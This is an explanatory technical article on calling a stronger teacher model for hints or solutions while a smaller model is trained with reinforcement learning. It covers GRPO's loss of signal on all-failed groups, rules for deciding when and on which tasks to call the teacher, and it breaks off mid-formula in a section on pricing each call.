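# Calling a stronger external model for help while a smaller model is trained by reinforcement learning

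## Why hard tasks teach a small model nothing, and what a stronger model can add

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated attempts more likely. Developers use this method to improve small models at mathematics, programming and using websites. It has little effect on tasks the model never solves, because when every attempt earns nothing, there is nothing to reinforce. One remedy is to have a stronger model supply a hint, a next action or a complete solution during training. The small model is then the learner and the stronger one is the teacher, whose weights normally stay fixed. Each request to the teacher, or call, costs money or takes computing time, and a learner that practises only with help may end up depending on it.

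### Training on answers that a program can check

The older practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback scores a model's output with a second network that predicts what people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that replaces this network with a checking function. The function checks whether the learner's final answer matches the known one, or whether the output follows an instruction, and returns a fixed reward on success and zero otherwise. For programming tasks, the check can be a set of tests. This reward needs no human judge, but it is coarse, because a solution with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth gets the same zero as one that is wrong throughout.

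The usual algorithm for turning these rewards into weight updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict how much reward the learner should expect, and judges each attempt against that prediction. The additional network is typically about as large as the learner, so it takes a good deal of memory and computation. GRPO does without it. The learner attempts the same task G times, each complete attempt being one rollout, and the average reward of the group serves as the yardstick. Rollout i, with reward r_i, receives the advantage

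A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update then raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in a rollout with a negative one. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the learner and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model (the KL term). In the original experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model generated 64 rollouts per question, and its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

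### What happens when every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is zero, and so are the mean and standard deviation. Each advantage would then be zero divided by zero, so programmers commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*. This makes all eight advantages zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Only the KL term can still move the weights, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, and that term carries no information about how to solve the task. Some recent training runs leave it out.

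A group in which every rollout succeeds produces the same zero. That case matters less here, because the learner can already do the task.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how the update depends on the split between correct and wrong rollouts. When k of G rollouts are correct, the update points from the wrong rollouts towards the correct ones, and its multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. For eight rollouts, the multiplier is 0.5 at an even split, 0.33 with a single success and 0 with none. A single success therefore gives about two thirds of the largest possible multiplier, and going from no successes to one raises the multiplier more than going from one to four. The result applies to right-or-wrong rewards and the first update after sampling, ignoring clipping and the KL term.

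### The chance of a mixed group

How often a task teaches anything depends on p, the probability that one rollout succeeds. The learner's weights do not change while it produces a group, so the G rollouts are independent draws. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Every other outcome is a mixed group, which gives

s(p;G) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

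With G = 8 and p = 0.5, eight successes and eight failures each have probability 1/256, and s is about 0.99. At p = 0.01, the chance of eight failures is 0.99^8, or about 0.923, and the chance of eight successes is negligible. s is then about 0.08, and about twelve groups in thirteen are wasted. For small p, s is roughly G times p, as Xia and colleagues point out, so a task with a tenth of the success rate yields a usable group about a tenth as often.

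A larger group is more likely to contain both a success and a failure, but it requires more rollouts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives that a task with success rate p needs an expected 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts to produce at least one of each. The table lists this number alongside the chance of a mixed group.

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 64 | Expected rollouts until both outcomes appear |
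|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | above 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no number suffices |

Unanimous groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which another team had recorded 64 rollouts each by Llama-3.1-8B. At G = 8, 44% of groups would give no signal, and at G = 64 the share would still be 17%. The model failed all 64 rollouts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%. Bay and Yearick call these two portions irreducible, which is a slight overstatement for the hard problems, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has about an even chance of showing no success in 64 tries. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found unanimous groups in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps in an actual run on MATH with G = 8. The share rose from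 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a peak of 85% of groups during training.

These figures mix tasks that are too hard with tasks that are too easy, and the share of easy ones grows during a successful run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop while other metrics look healthy. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with a success rate near zero the "dead zone". On its hard set, plain GRPO solved only about 35% of problems even with 16 attempts at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found that those with a higher share of all-failed problems tended to perform worse. This correlation is weak evidence that the failed groups cause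 the lower performance, since a model that is worse for any other reason will also fail more problems.

Two remedies work without a stronger model. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail and draws new tasks until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. Every group then contributes to the update, but, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects, the hard tasks are left out. *Reinforce-Ada* instead samples more rollouts for harder tasks, which is reasonable at a success rate of 5% but takes too many rollouts at 0.1%.

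### What the teacher changes, and three decisions it forces

A teacher's help can raise p, the learner's success rate on a task. If a hint lifts p from 0.01 to 0.25, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures rises from 0.08 to 0.90. One call then replaces about a hundred rollouts. If p is truly zero, no amount of sampling will produce a success, and the missing step has to come from outside the learner. The teacher can also write a successful solution for the learner to imitate.

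Help from a stronger model may not improve training. The teacher may fail the task too. In *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the teacher, GPT-4o, solved 84 of 125 web tasks, while the untrained learner solved 30. A call about one of the other 41 would probably have produced nothing usable. A hint can also do too much of the task. If it performs the decisive step, it produces correct rollouts that the learner would hardly ever write without it, a problem that Xia and colleagues measure as hint reliance.

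Any system with a teacher therefore has to make three decisions. The first is which tasks, or which moments within a long task, to ask about, because asking about everything wastes calls on tasks the learner can already do and tasks the teacher can't do either. The second is what to ask for, since a hint, a single action and a full solution differ in price and in how much work they leave to the learner. The third is when to stop asking, both within a task and over training as a whole, because the goal is a learner that can work without the teacher.

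That purpose distinguishes help during training from the more familiar practice of sending difficult requests to a larger model after deployment. In a deployed product, the customer gets the larger model's answer, but the small model's weights can stay unchanged, in which case the same request will be just as hard for it next time. During training, the larger model's answer is useful only for how it changes the small model's weights.

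The two uses call for different measurements. Assisted performance is the learner's success rate with the teacher available, and unaided performance is its success rate without it. A system can score well on the first and badly on the second, so a reported success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is. Xia and colleagues never use their hint writer at evaluation, so their accuracies are unaided. Zhang and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which the learner is already in use and attempts each task alone. A failure may trigger a call to the teacher, whose solution is then used to update the learner before the next task arrives. Their main measure is success at the first attempt, which is unaided because the learner makes that attempt before any call to the teacher on that task.

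### Earlier work on rationing advice

The problem of spending a limited amount of teaching well is older than language models. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let one game-playing program advise another. The student played, the teacher watched, and in at most n situations the teacher could name the action to take. Torrey and Taylor compared four ways of spending the n pieces of advice:

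- Early advising spends them on the first n situations.
- Importance advising saves them for situations in which the choice of action matters, which the teacher judges by the gap between the highest and the lowest long-run reward it expects from the available actions.
- Mistake correcting adds the condition that the student has announced a wrong action.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with the teacher's guess at what the student will do.

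In Pac-Man, the teacher could give at most 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, while the student trained for up to 1,000 games. For one kind of student, advice given at the very start did not significantly improve on learning alone, but using the same amount on important situations or on mistakes did. Students could also benefit from a weaker teacher and go on to outperform it. Torrey and Taylor switched the teaching off whenever they tested a student, so they measured these gains without the teacher's help. They did not settle how to set the threshold for importance, but tried ten values for each teacher and reported the best. Their measure also needs a teacher that can assign a number to every available action, which a commercial language model does not ordinarily do. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement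 Learning Agents*, later replaced the hand-made rules with a teacher that learns when to advise.

A second line of work comes from imitation learning, in which a robot or program copies an expert. When a learner trained on recorded demonstrations makes a mistake, it ends up in a situation the expert never met, where further mistakes are likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the result that a learner with error probability ε in the expert's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, that is 25 mistakes, compared with half a mistake if errors did not compound. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data, retrains, and repeats.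 Under suitable conditions, the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T rather than T². The expert may also act part of the time at first, with its share shrinking each round. DAgger does not limit the number of questions, and the expert has to label every situation the learner visits.

Later variants ask the expert for help less often. SafeDAgger, from 2016, calls the expert only where it predicts that the learner's action will differ from the expert's. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, object that such a difference can be harmless when a robot arm moves through free space but can cause failure when the arm is about to grasp something. In their method, the robot asks for human help when the situation is novel, as measured by disagreement among several copies of the learner, or risky, as measured by a low estimated chance of finishing the task. The user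 sets the share of time steps that may trigger a request, and the method derives its thresholds from that. With a share of 5%, a situation counts as risky if its risk score is in the top 5% of those the robot has met so far, and novelty works the same way. Hoque and colleagues also report a 100% success rate in use, but with the robot still able to call for help. Zhang and colleagues identify two things missing from this whole family of methods. The rules for asking depend on the learner's uncertainty and never estimate whether the expert can solve the task, and they do not select which parts of the expert's demonstration are worth keeping. The first omission did little harm when the expert was a competent human, but it matters more when the teacher is a language model that fails a third of the time.

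When2Ask, first published in 2023, applied the question of when to ask for help to language models. *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that follows a language model's plans to find a key and open a door in a simple grid world. At every step, a small network decides whether to continue with the current plan or ask for a new one. Reinforcement learning trains this network on the task reward, minus a penalty each time it asks and receives the plan it already had. In the hardest version, with several coloured keys, the agent asked 3.3 times per task and succeeded in 83% of tests. An agent that asked at every step made 62 requests per task and succeeded in 49%, and one that followed fixed rules for asking made two requests and succeeded in 43%.

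The agent had thus learned when to ask for a plan but not how to make one, so the language model still had to produce the plans at test time. Hu and colleagues programmed the agent's basic skills, such as walking to an object or picking it up, by hand. All the trained agent's success rates were measured with the language model's help, and the experiments did not test it without that help.

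## Choosing which training tasks to hand over

A mathematics training set can hold tens of thousands of problems, most of which are not worth a call to the teacher. Researchers select the rest by asking whether the learner fails the task, whether the teacher is likely to solve it, and how much the learner stands to gain from it. These criteria often conflict. The teacher also fails many of the tasks that the learner fails, and the learner usually needs no help with the tasks that make the best practice.

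### Calling only after every rollout fails

The simplest rule is to help the learner only when all its unaided rollouts fail. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in a training method called Guide. The learner first produces k rollouts from the problem alone. If at least one succeeds, training continues as usual. If all k fail, the system adds a hint to the problem and the learner produces k more. The hint gives general direction, but the learner still writes the whole solution. The update then corrects for the hint's presence, because the learner will later have to work without one.

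The 93,700 training problems came with solutions written by people. GPT-4o turned these solutions into hints like those a tutor might give, so it did not have to solve the problems itself.

Qwen-2.5-Math-7B was the model being trained, and it had no help during any test. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, it solved 51.0% of problems on the first attempt after training with Guide, compared with 49.3% after plain GRPO, 47.9% after GRPO with unanimous groups filtered out, and 38.4% before any training. Given 16 attempts, it solved 70.2% of problems at least once after training with Guide and 67.1% after plain GRPO. When Nath and colleagues doubled the length limit on the model's text, Guide's first-attempt gain for the 7B model shrank to 0.3 points, and Guide scored ten points lower than GRPO on AIME 24, a small set of competition problems. A 32B model gained 3.4 points on average.

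The best evidence for the rule comes from a comparison of three thresholds. Giving hints only when every rollout failed produced the 51.0% average, and giving them whenever fewer than a quarter of the rollouts succeeded produced 50.5%. Giving hints on every task produced 41.0%, more than eight points below training with no hints. Helping with tasks the learner could already do was therefore harmful in this experiment. Nath and colleagues suggest that constant guidance keeps the model from developing its own reasoning.

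Later systems use the same trigger. Xia and colleagues call their hint writer only when every rollout in a group fails. They give it one of the failed rollouts and a reference solution so that the hint can address the learner's mistake. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheduler that turns hints on only when a group yields no signal. As the learner improves, fewer groups fail, so hints become rarer without a fixed timetable.

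Eight failures are weak evidence that a task is out of reach. A learner that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail eight times in a row on 17% of its visits to that task. Some calls will therefore go to tasks the learner can sometimes solve alone. The small difference between the two stricter thresholds in Guide suggests that these calls do little harm to accuracy, though they still cost money.

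More rollouts make the test more reliable. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, counted a problem as unsolvable only if the learner failed all 64 attempts, which a learner with a 10% success rate would do about once in 850 cases. Of 2,000 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 this way. Zhu and Han then trained the model on all 2,000 with plain GRPO for 1,200 steps. The share of the 147 with at least one success in eight attempts rose to about 24% by step 300 to 400 and then levelled off. More than three quarters still had no success at the end, so waiting for ordinary training would have failed for most of them.

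The same problems were good training material when the learner had help. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 136 of the 147, and Zhu and Han kept the 128 with the shortest combined text. They trained a fresh copy of the learner on these alone, showing it part of the teacher's solution and gradually showing less. After the same number of steps, the best version of this method averaged 47.3% on nine benchmarks without help, compared with 44.3% for GRPO on all 2,000 problems. For a 0.6B learner, the figures were 34.0% and 31.3%. Nearly a third of the larger learner's gain came from one benchmark, a set of 22 unsolvable problems held out from training. On 200 ordinary problems from the same source, plain GRPO scored slightly higher, 68.6% against 68.2%.

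A softer version of the failure test adjusts the weight given to the teacher's help. It applies to on-policy distillation, where the teacher assigns a probability to each token in a rollout the learner has written, and the update moves the learner towards the tokens the teacher rates as more probable. *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) adds this signal to GRPO for failed rollouts only, and multiplies it by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the share of rollouts in the group that succeeded. With γ = 1, the teacher's weight is 1 when the whole group fails and 0.5 when half of it does. On programming tasks, average accuracy over eight attempts was 1.7 points higher than with GRPO for a 0.6B learner and 1.8 points higher for a 1.7B learner. In mathematics, it stayed within half a point of GRPO.

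Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, do the opposite and skip all-failed groups. Their system sends the teacher a failed rollout only if another rollout on the same problem succeeded, because it uses the success as a reference for deciding which failure to send. To test the choice of problems separately, they picked failures at random and limited the teacher to 5% of the tokens it would read if it scored everything. Across three teacher–learner pairs, restricting calls to groups with both successes and failures improved average accuracy by 0.34 to 0.47 points over drawing rollouts from all problems.

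This result is less of a contradiction than it looks. The comparison group included problems the learner always solved as well as ones it always failed, so the experiment does not show that all-failed problems in particular were a poor use of the teacher. Chen and colleagues also say that they do not assume the skipped problems lack learning value. Their learner gets its updates from the teacher alone, whereas in DiffGate, GRPO already gets a signal from mixed groups, so the teacher adds most where GRPO gets none. The failure trigger makes most sense when GRPO is running anyway and the teacher supplies something the learner could not produce, such as a missing step.

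### Checking whether the teacher can solve the task

Tasks that the learner fails are harder than average for the teacher too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on web tasks, the teacher, GPT-4o, solved 67% of the 125 short tasks in MiniWoB, such as filling in forms and handling email. When the system called it after the learner failed, only 46 of 87 calls (53%) produced a usable solution. On TimeWarp, which has 150 longer tasks, GPT-4o solved 49% overall but only 40 of the 111 tasks that the learner had failed (36%). A rule based only on the learner's failures therefore directs calls to tasks that the teacher is less likely to solve.

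The problem does not arise in the same way when the teacher has a correct solution in front of it, as GPT-4o did in Guide. It matters when the teacher has to work out the solution itself. Zhang and colleagues deal with it by estimating, before each call, how likely the teacher is to succeed. Their gate works as follows:

1. The learner attempts the task once. If it succeeds, there is no call.
2. After a failure, an embedding model converts the task's name and goal into a list of numbers, such that tasks with similar meanings get similar lists.
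3. The system searches its memory of earlier calls for the ten most similar tasks. Each entry i records an outcome y_i, which is 1 if the teacher produced a usable solution and 0 if it did not.
4. The system estimates teacher solvability as a weighted average of these outcomes, p̂ = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i. The weight is w_i = exp(−d_i/0.16), where d_i is the distance between the two tasks' lists, so closer tasks count for more.
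5. If p̂ reaches a threshold, the system calls the teacher. The threshold is 0.35 on MiniWoB and 0.30 on TimeWarp.
6. If the memory is empty or the weights add up to less than 0.5, the system makes the call whatever the estimate. This exploration fallback prevents it from giving up on kinds of task it has hardly tried.
7. After each call, the system adds the outcome to its memory.

Suppose the memory holds three similar tasks. The teacher solved the one at distance 0.04 and failed the two at distances 0.08 and 0.16. Their weights are 0.78, 0.61 and 0.37. The estimate is 0.78/1.75, or about 0.44, so the system makes the call even though the teacher failed two of the three tasks.

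The fallback helps when evidence is missing, but a single unlucky result can still mislead the system. One past task within a distance of 0.11 has a weight above 0.5, which is enough to switch the fallback off. If the teacher happened to fail that task, the estimate is zero and the system doesn't call the teacher. It then learns nothing about whether the teacher would have succeeded this time, and the estimate can change only through calls on other nearby tasks.

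This study trains the learner with preference optimization rather than GRPO, so there are no groups of rollouts. Each usable call gives a pair of attempts at the same task, a success by the teacher and a failure by the learner, and training raises the probability of the success relative to the failure. Zhang and colleagues tried two objectives. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) measures the change in probability against a reference copy of the learner, while SimPO doesn't use a reference copy.

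The full method also includes turn selection, which trims each pair to a few steps. It keeps the actions in the teacher's attempt that the learner gives the lowest probability, and the mistakes in the learner's attempt that the learner is most likely to repeat. Turn selection does not decide which tasks to hand over, but it changes what the learner learns and therefore which later tasks it fails. The table separates the two parts, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the learner. Each cell gives the number of tasks the learner solved at its first, unaided attempt, followed by the number of calls.

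| Benchmark and objective | No gate | Gate only | Gate and turn selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DPO | 37.5 of 125; 87 calls | 38.0; 70.5 calls | 40.5; 65 calls |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 of 125; 76.5 calls | 42.0; 55.5 calls | 40.5; 63.5 calls |
| TimeWarp, DPO | 41.0 of 150; 105 calls | 39.5; 82 calls | 39.0; 76.5 calls |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50.0 of 150; 97.5 calls | 46.0; 73 calls | 46.0; 77 calls |

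The gate accounts for essentially all the saving in calls. On its own it cut calls by 19% to 27%. Adding turn selection cut them slightly further with DPO but raised them again with SimPO. The gate alone did not make the learner better, as successes rose by half a task in one case and fell by 1.5 to 4 tasks in the other three. The best result was a rise from 37.5 to 40.5 on MiniWoB with DPO, and almost all of that rise came after adding turn selection.

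Zhang and colleagues call the success rates with and without their method comparable, which is fair for the DPO results. With SimPO, however, the full method had four fewer successes on each benchmark, or 8% to 9% of the total. On TimeWarp, the reported spread between runs is three tasks either way, nearly as large as the loss. On MiniWoB, it is 1.5 tasks or less, so the loss is harder to attribute to chance. SimPO without a gate was also the most successful version on both benchmarks, so the savings came with fewer successes for the best available learner.

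In one DPO run on MiniWoB, 41 of 87 calls failed to produce a usable solution without the gate, and 29 of 70 failed with it. The gate therefore avoided 12 useless calls, but the number of usable solutions also fell by 5, from 46 to 41. This comparison is rough because the two learners diverged as training went on.

To study the gate without this complication, Zhang and colleagues replayed the 111 failures from a TimeWarp run in a fixed order and compared the gate with random choice. The gate needed 45 calls to find 20 usable solutions, while random choice needed 56.6 on average. Over the whole stream, the gate made 85 calls and found 35 of the 40 usable solutions. Random choice would have found about 31 with as many calls. The gate's calls produced a usable solution 41% of the time, compared with 36% when calling on every failure. Similarity between task descriptions apparently helps predict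 what the teacher can do, but only a little. A slightly higher threshold of 0.35 did better in the replay, finding the same 35 solutions in 79 calls.

A more direct test is to let the teacher try the task and check its answers. *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) applies this to on-policy distillation. The teacher makes three attempts at each problem. If at least two are correct, the learner trains on the teacher's token probabilities. Otherwise, it trains on its own rollouts with GRPO. The teachers are copies of the learner's base model that the team had already trained with GRPO in a single subject, so they are stronger than the learner but no larger.

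The AllSpark Team also tested whether the teacher's own confidence could replace these attempts. They drew ten teacher answers to each of 2,400 problems per subject and measured how well confidence separated the problems the teacher usually solved from those it usually did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, confidence scored 0.73 in mathematics but only 0.51 in programming, so a gate based on it would have been almost useless for programming. On programming problems that the teacher failed more than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time.

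Checking the teacher raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and instruction following. A 4B learner scored 56.7%, compared with 54.6% under ungated distillation, and a 35B learner scored 63.5%, compared with 62.4%. Part of the gain comes from discarding the teacher's signal on rejected problems. In mathematics, a version that did this without replacing the signal beat ungated distillation by 1.3 points at 4B, although at 35B the difference was only 0.07 points.

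Three attempts give only a coarse estimate of how often the teacher solves a problem. A teacher that solves a problem 30% of the time will pass the two-of-three test in 22% of cases, and one that solves it 80% of the time will fail in 10%. A stricter gate is not necessarily better. In a separate test with five attempts, accuracy was highest when the gate required three correct answers. When it required all five, the score on one competition benchmark dropped to 52.0%, below the 54.3% of ungated distillation.

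The two approaches suit different teachers. The AllSpark Team ran its teacher on its own hardware, which was idle most of the time, so the extra attempts slowed training by only about 6% in the run where the team measured it. With a commercial model, three attempts per problem mean paying for three more calls, so the memory that Zhang and colleagues use is much cheaper. Its records of what the teacher could solve also stay valid, because the teacher's weights are fixed.

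### Tasks worth practising and tasks worth help

The learner's own success rate offers a third basis for choosing tasks. Most work on this concerns practice, meaning tasks on which the learner trains by itself. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BOTS*, score each task by

u = −|p̂ − 0.5|,

where p̂ is an estimate of the learner's current success rate. The best possible score is 0, for a task the learner solves half the time, where mixed groups are most common.

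BOTS, short for Bayesian Online Task Selection, has to estimate p̂ without running every task at every step. It describes its knowledge of each task by a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates between 0 and 1. The curve has two parameters, α and β, which act as running counts of successes and failures, and its mean is α/(α + β). When the learner attempts a task, the system updates them to

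α ← (1 − λ)α + λα₀ + successes, and β ← (1 − λ)β + λβ₀ + failures.

Here α₀ and β₀ are the starting values, and λ controls how fast old results lose weight, which is necessary because the learner is changing. With both starting values at 1 and λ = 0.1, one success in eight rollouts gives α = 2 and β = 8, for a mean of 0.2. If four of eight rollouts succeed on the next visit, α becomes 5.9 and β becomes 11.3, and the mean rises to 0.34.

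For tasks outside the current batch, BOTS adds a smaller amount of inferred evidence. It uses recorded success rates from a weak and a strong reference model to estimate where the learner lies between them on the current batch, then applies that position to other tasks. If the learner is 40% of the way from the weak model to the strong one, and the two models solve another task 10% and 60% of the time, the learner's inferred success rate on that task is 30%.

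The system then chooses tasks by Thompson sampling. It draws one random value from each task's curve and picks the tasks whose draws are closest to 0.5. It rarely picks a task with a well-established rate of 0.2. If the learner has never tried a task, its curve is flat and its draw can land anywhere, so the system sometimes picks it and can find out whether it is useful.

This score can't be used to identify which tasks need help. A task the learner solves 1% of the time and one it solves 99% of the time both score −0.49. That is sensible for choosing practice tasks, since neither is likely to produce a mixed group. But the hard task is a strong candidate for help, while the mastered one should never trigger a call. The highest score goes to a task with a success rate of 0.5, which is the best practice available and needs no teacher.

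Other rules for selecting practice tasks make the same division with coarser cutoffs. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups are mixed when the success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the exact rate makes little difference within that band. The method in *sGPO* (2026) removes tasks with a success rate above 0.75. It also leaves tasks with no success in eight attempts out of its main training set, apart from a small sample that it mixes back in. A failure trigger would send these unsolved tasks to the teacher, so the two kinds of rule can be used together on different parts of the training set.

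Any list of such tasks goes out of date as the learner trains. In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each task affected the learner's weights during GRPO. The most useful tasks were those of intermediate difficulty on which the learner was also unsure what to write next. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the usefulness of a large share of tasks changed, and choices based on earlier results became steadily worse. Similarly, about a quarter of the problems that Zhu and Han classed as unsolvable before training had become solvable with plain GRPO by step 400, so calling the teacher on them after that point would have helped little. The learner's stored results therefore need refreshing, though the teacher's can be kept indefinitely.

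Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how much a learner will improve on a task with further training. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 passes and tracked its reward on each one. Among problems with similar initial success rates, the learner improved steadily on some but stayed near zero or got worse on others. Zhou and colleagues define learnability as how much the learner's performance on a task can be expected to improve with further training under a given set-up. They use solvability for the learner's current success rate, not the teacher's.

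About 41% of the problems counted as learnable. Training on these alone reached the same accuracy as training on the full set, about 41% over six benchmarks, in 3.6 times fewer steps. When Zhou and colleagues trained separate models on two different samples that shared 256 problems, the runs agreed closely on which of the shared problems were learnable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The speed-up does not include the steps needed to identify the learnable problems, which took a full training run in this experiment.

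For practical use they propose a cheaper estimate from a short trial run on a small sample of the problems. Each problem gets the score

(1 − r_early) × max(0, r_late − r_early),

where r_early and r_late are the learner's average reward on it early and late in the trial. The first factor measures the room for improvement and the second the improvement achieved. A problem that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.36, one that goes from 0.7 to 0.9 scores 0.06, and one that stays at zero scores nothing.

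Like the BOTS score, this one ranks tasks for practice, but it also suggests a way to refine the failure trigger. If the learner fails two tasks but is about to learn one of them through ordinary training, a call is more useful on the other. Zhou and colleagues did not test this. They also did not measure how tasks respond once a teacher is involved, so a problem that stays at zero for 20 passes may still become learnable with a single hint.

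### A worked score for help

The calculation below is an illustration and comes from none of these studies. It combines the three tests in one number by asking how much a call raises the chance that a group of eight rollouts is mixed, and how likely the teacher is to deliver:

help utility = q × [s(p_h; 8) − s(p; 8)].

Here q is teacher solvability, p is the learner's success rate without help, p_h is its success rate with a good hint, and s is the chance of a mixed group. The formula assumes that a call has no effect if the teacher fails.

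| Task | p | p_h | Rise in s | q | Help utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the learner, usually solved by the teacher | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.905 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Hard for both | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.905 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Sometimes solved by the learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.413 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.010 | 0.9 | −0.01 |
| Hard, with a hint that gives nearly everything away | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.072 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

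A failure trigger would treat the top two tasks alike, although a call on one is worth nine times as much as a call on the other. The task solved half the time gains nothing from help, and a stronger hint that raised its success rate to 0.8 would lower the chance of a mixed group from 0.99 to 0.83. Help can also raise the success rate on a hard task too far, as in the last row, where most groups then consist entirely of successes.

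Real hints do not always raise success as much as the example assumes. On the 147 unsolvable problems, Zhu and Han found that the chance of at least one success in eight attempts was 2.2% with no help, 34.0% with a quarter of the teacher's solution, 53.6% with half and 85.4% with all of it. Half a solution therefore raised the chance by 51 percentage points. These averages include the 11 problems that the teacher got wrong, so multiplying them by q would count its failures twice. They also include groups in which all eight attempts succeed, so they slightly overstate how often groups are mixed.

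The inputs p_h and q are hard to get, because a system has to estimate them before it makes the call. The score also leaves out the price of a hint. If a hint for the task at p = 0.1 costs a fifth as much as one for the task at p = 0.01, the easier task gives more than twice the utility per dollar, despite its lower score.

The more serious omission is transfer, meaning whether success with the hint leads to success without it. Nath and colleagues derive a formula for how much hints add to the improvement in unaided performance from one small update. The added improvement is proportional to p(1 − p)^k times the average advantage of the hinted rollouts. With k = 8 and that advantage held equal, the factor is 0.009 at p = 0.01 and 0.043 at p = 0.1, so the easier task benefits almost five times as much, which reverses the order in the table. At p = 0 the formula gives no benefit, however good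 the hint is.

Very hard tasks are more promising over a whole training run than this one-step formula implies. Zhu and Han trained a learner only on unsolvable problems, and its score without help on the 22 held-out problems of the same kind rose from 0.6% to 31.8%. Plain GRPO on the full set reached 23.9%. Their method reduced the hints for each problem as the learner began to succeed with fewer.

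## Estimating what one call is worth before making it

When the teacher helps once per task, the training system only has to choose which tasks to get help with. In a task with many steps, such as finding an object in a building, the learner could call the teacher at any step, and most of those calls would change nothing. To use calls well, the system has to estimate before each one how much the reply would improve the learner's next decision.

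### Why uncertainty is a poor trigger

A call is worth making only if the reply could change what the learner does. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, argue that the learner's uncertainty alone is the wrong measure. Suppose a learner enters an unfamiliar room and estimates that turning left is worth anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, while no other action could be worth more than 0.2. It is very unsure how much turning left is worth, but it should turn left whatever the teacher replies, so the call is worthless. In a familiar room, it may estimate that each of two doors is worth between 0.45 and 0.55. It is less unsure here, but a reply could change which door it takes.

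A call to the stronger model is worth making only if some likely reply would improve the smaller model's decision. How often that happens depends on what the stronger model might reply and what the smaller model would do without the reply.

### How the controller prices a reply

Shihab and colleagues built a controller that treats each call as a purchase. The learner in their experiments is not a language model but a small network that estimates the long-run reward, or value, of each action. The teacher is a language model that names one action. At each step, the controller works as follows:

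1. The learner proposes the action it would take alone. If a stored reply from an earlier call still applies, the controller can use that action instead.
2. A prediction model, trained on past replies, gives a probability for every possible reply, including one that the program cannot read.
3. For each possible reply, the controller works out what the learner would then do. The learner follows the advice only if the advice passes a safety test and the learner values the advised action at least as highly as its own.
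4. The controller averages the values of these decisions, weighted by the probabilities of the replies, and subtracts the value of acting without a call. The result is Δ̂, the estimated value of the call.
5. The controller calls the teacher if Δ̂ − β ≥ c and the budget is not exhausted. Here β is a margin for error in the estimate, and c is the price of a call, expressed in units of reward.

Written as a formula, the estimate is

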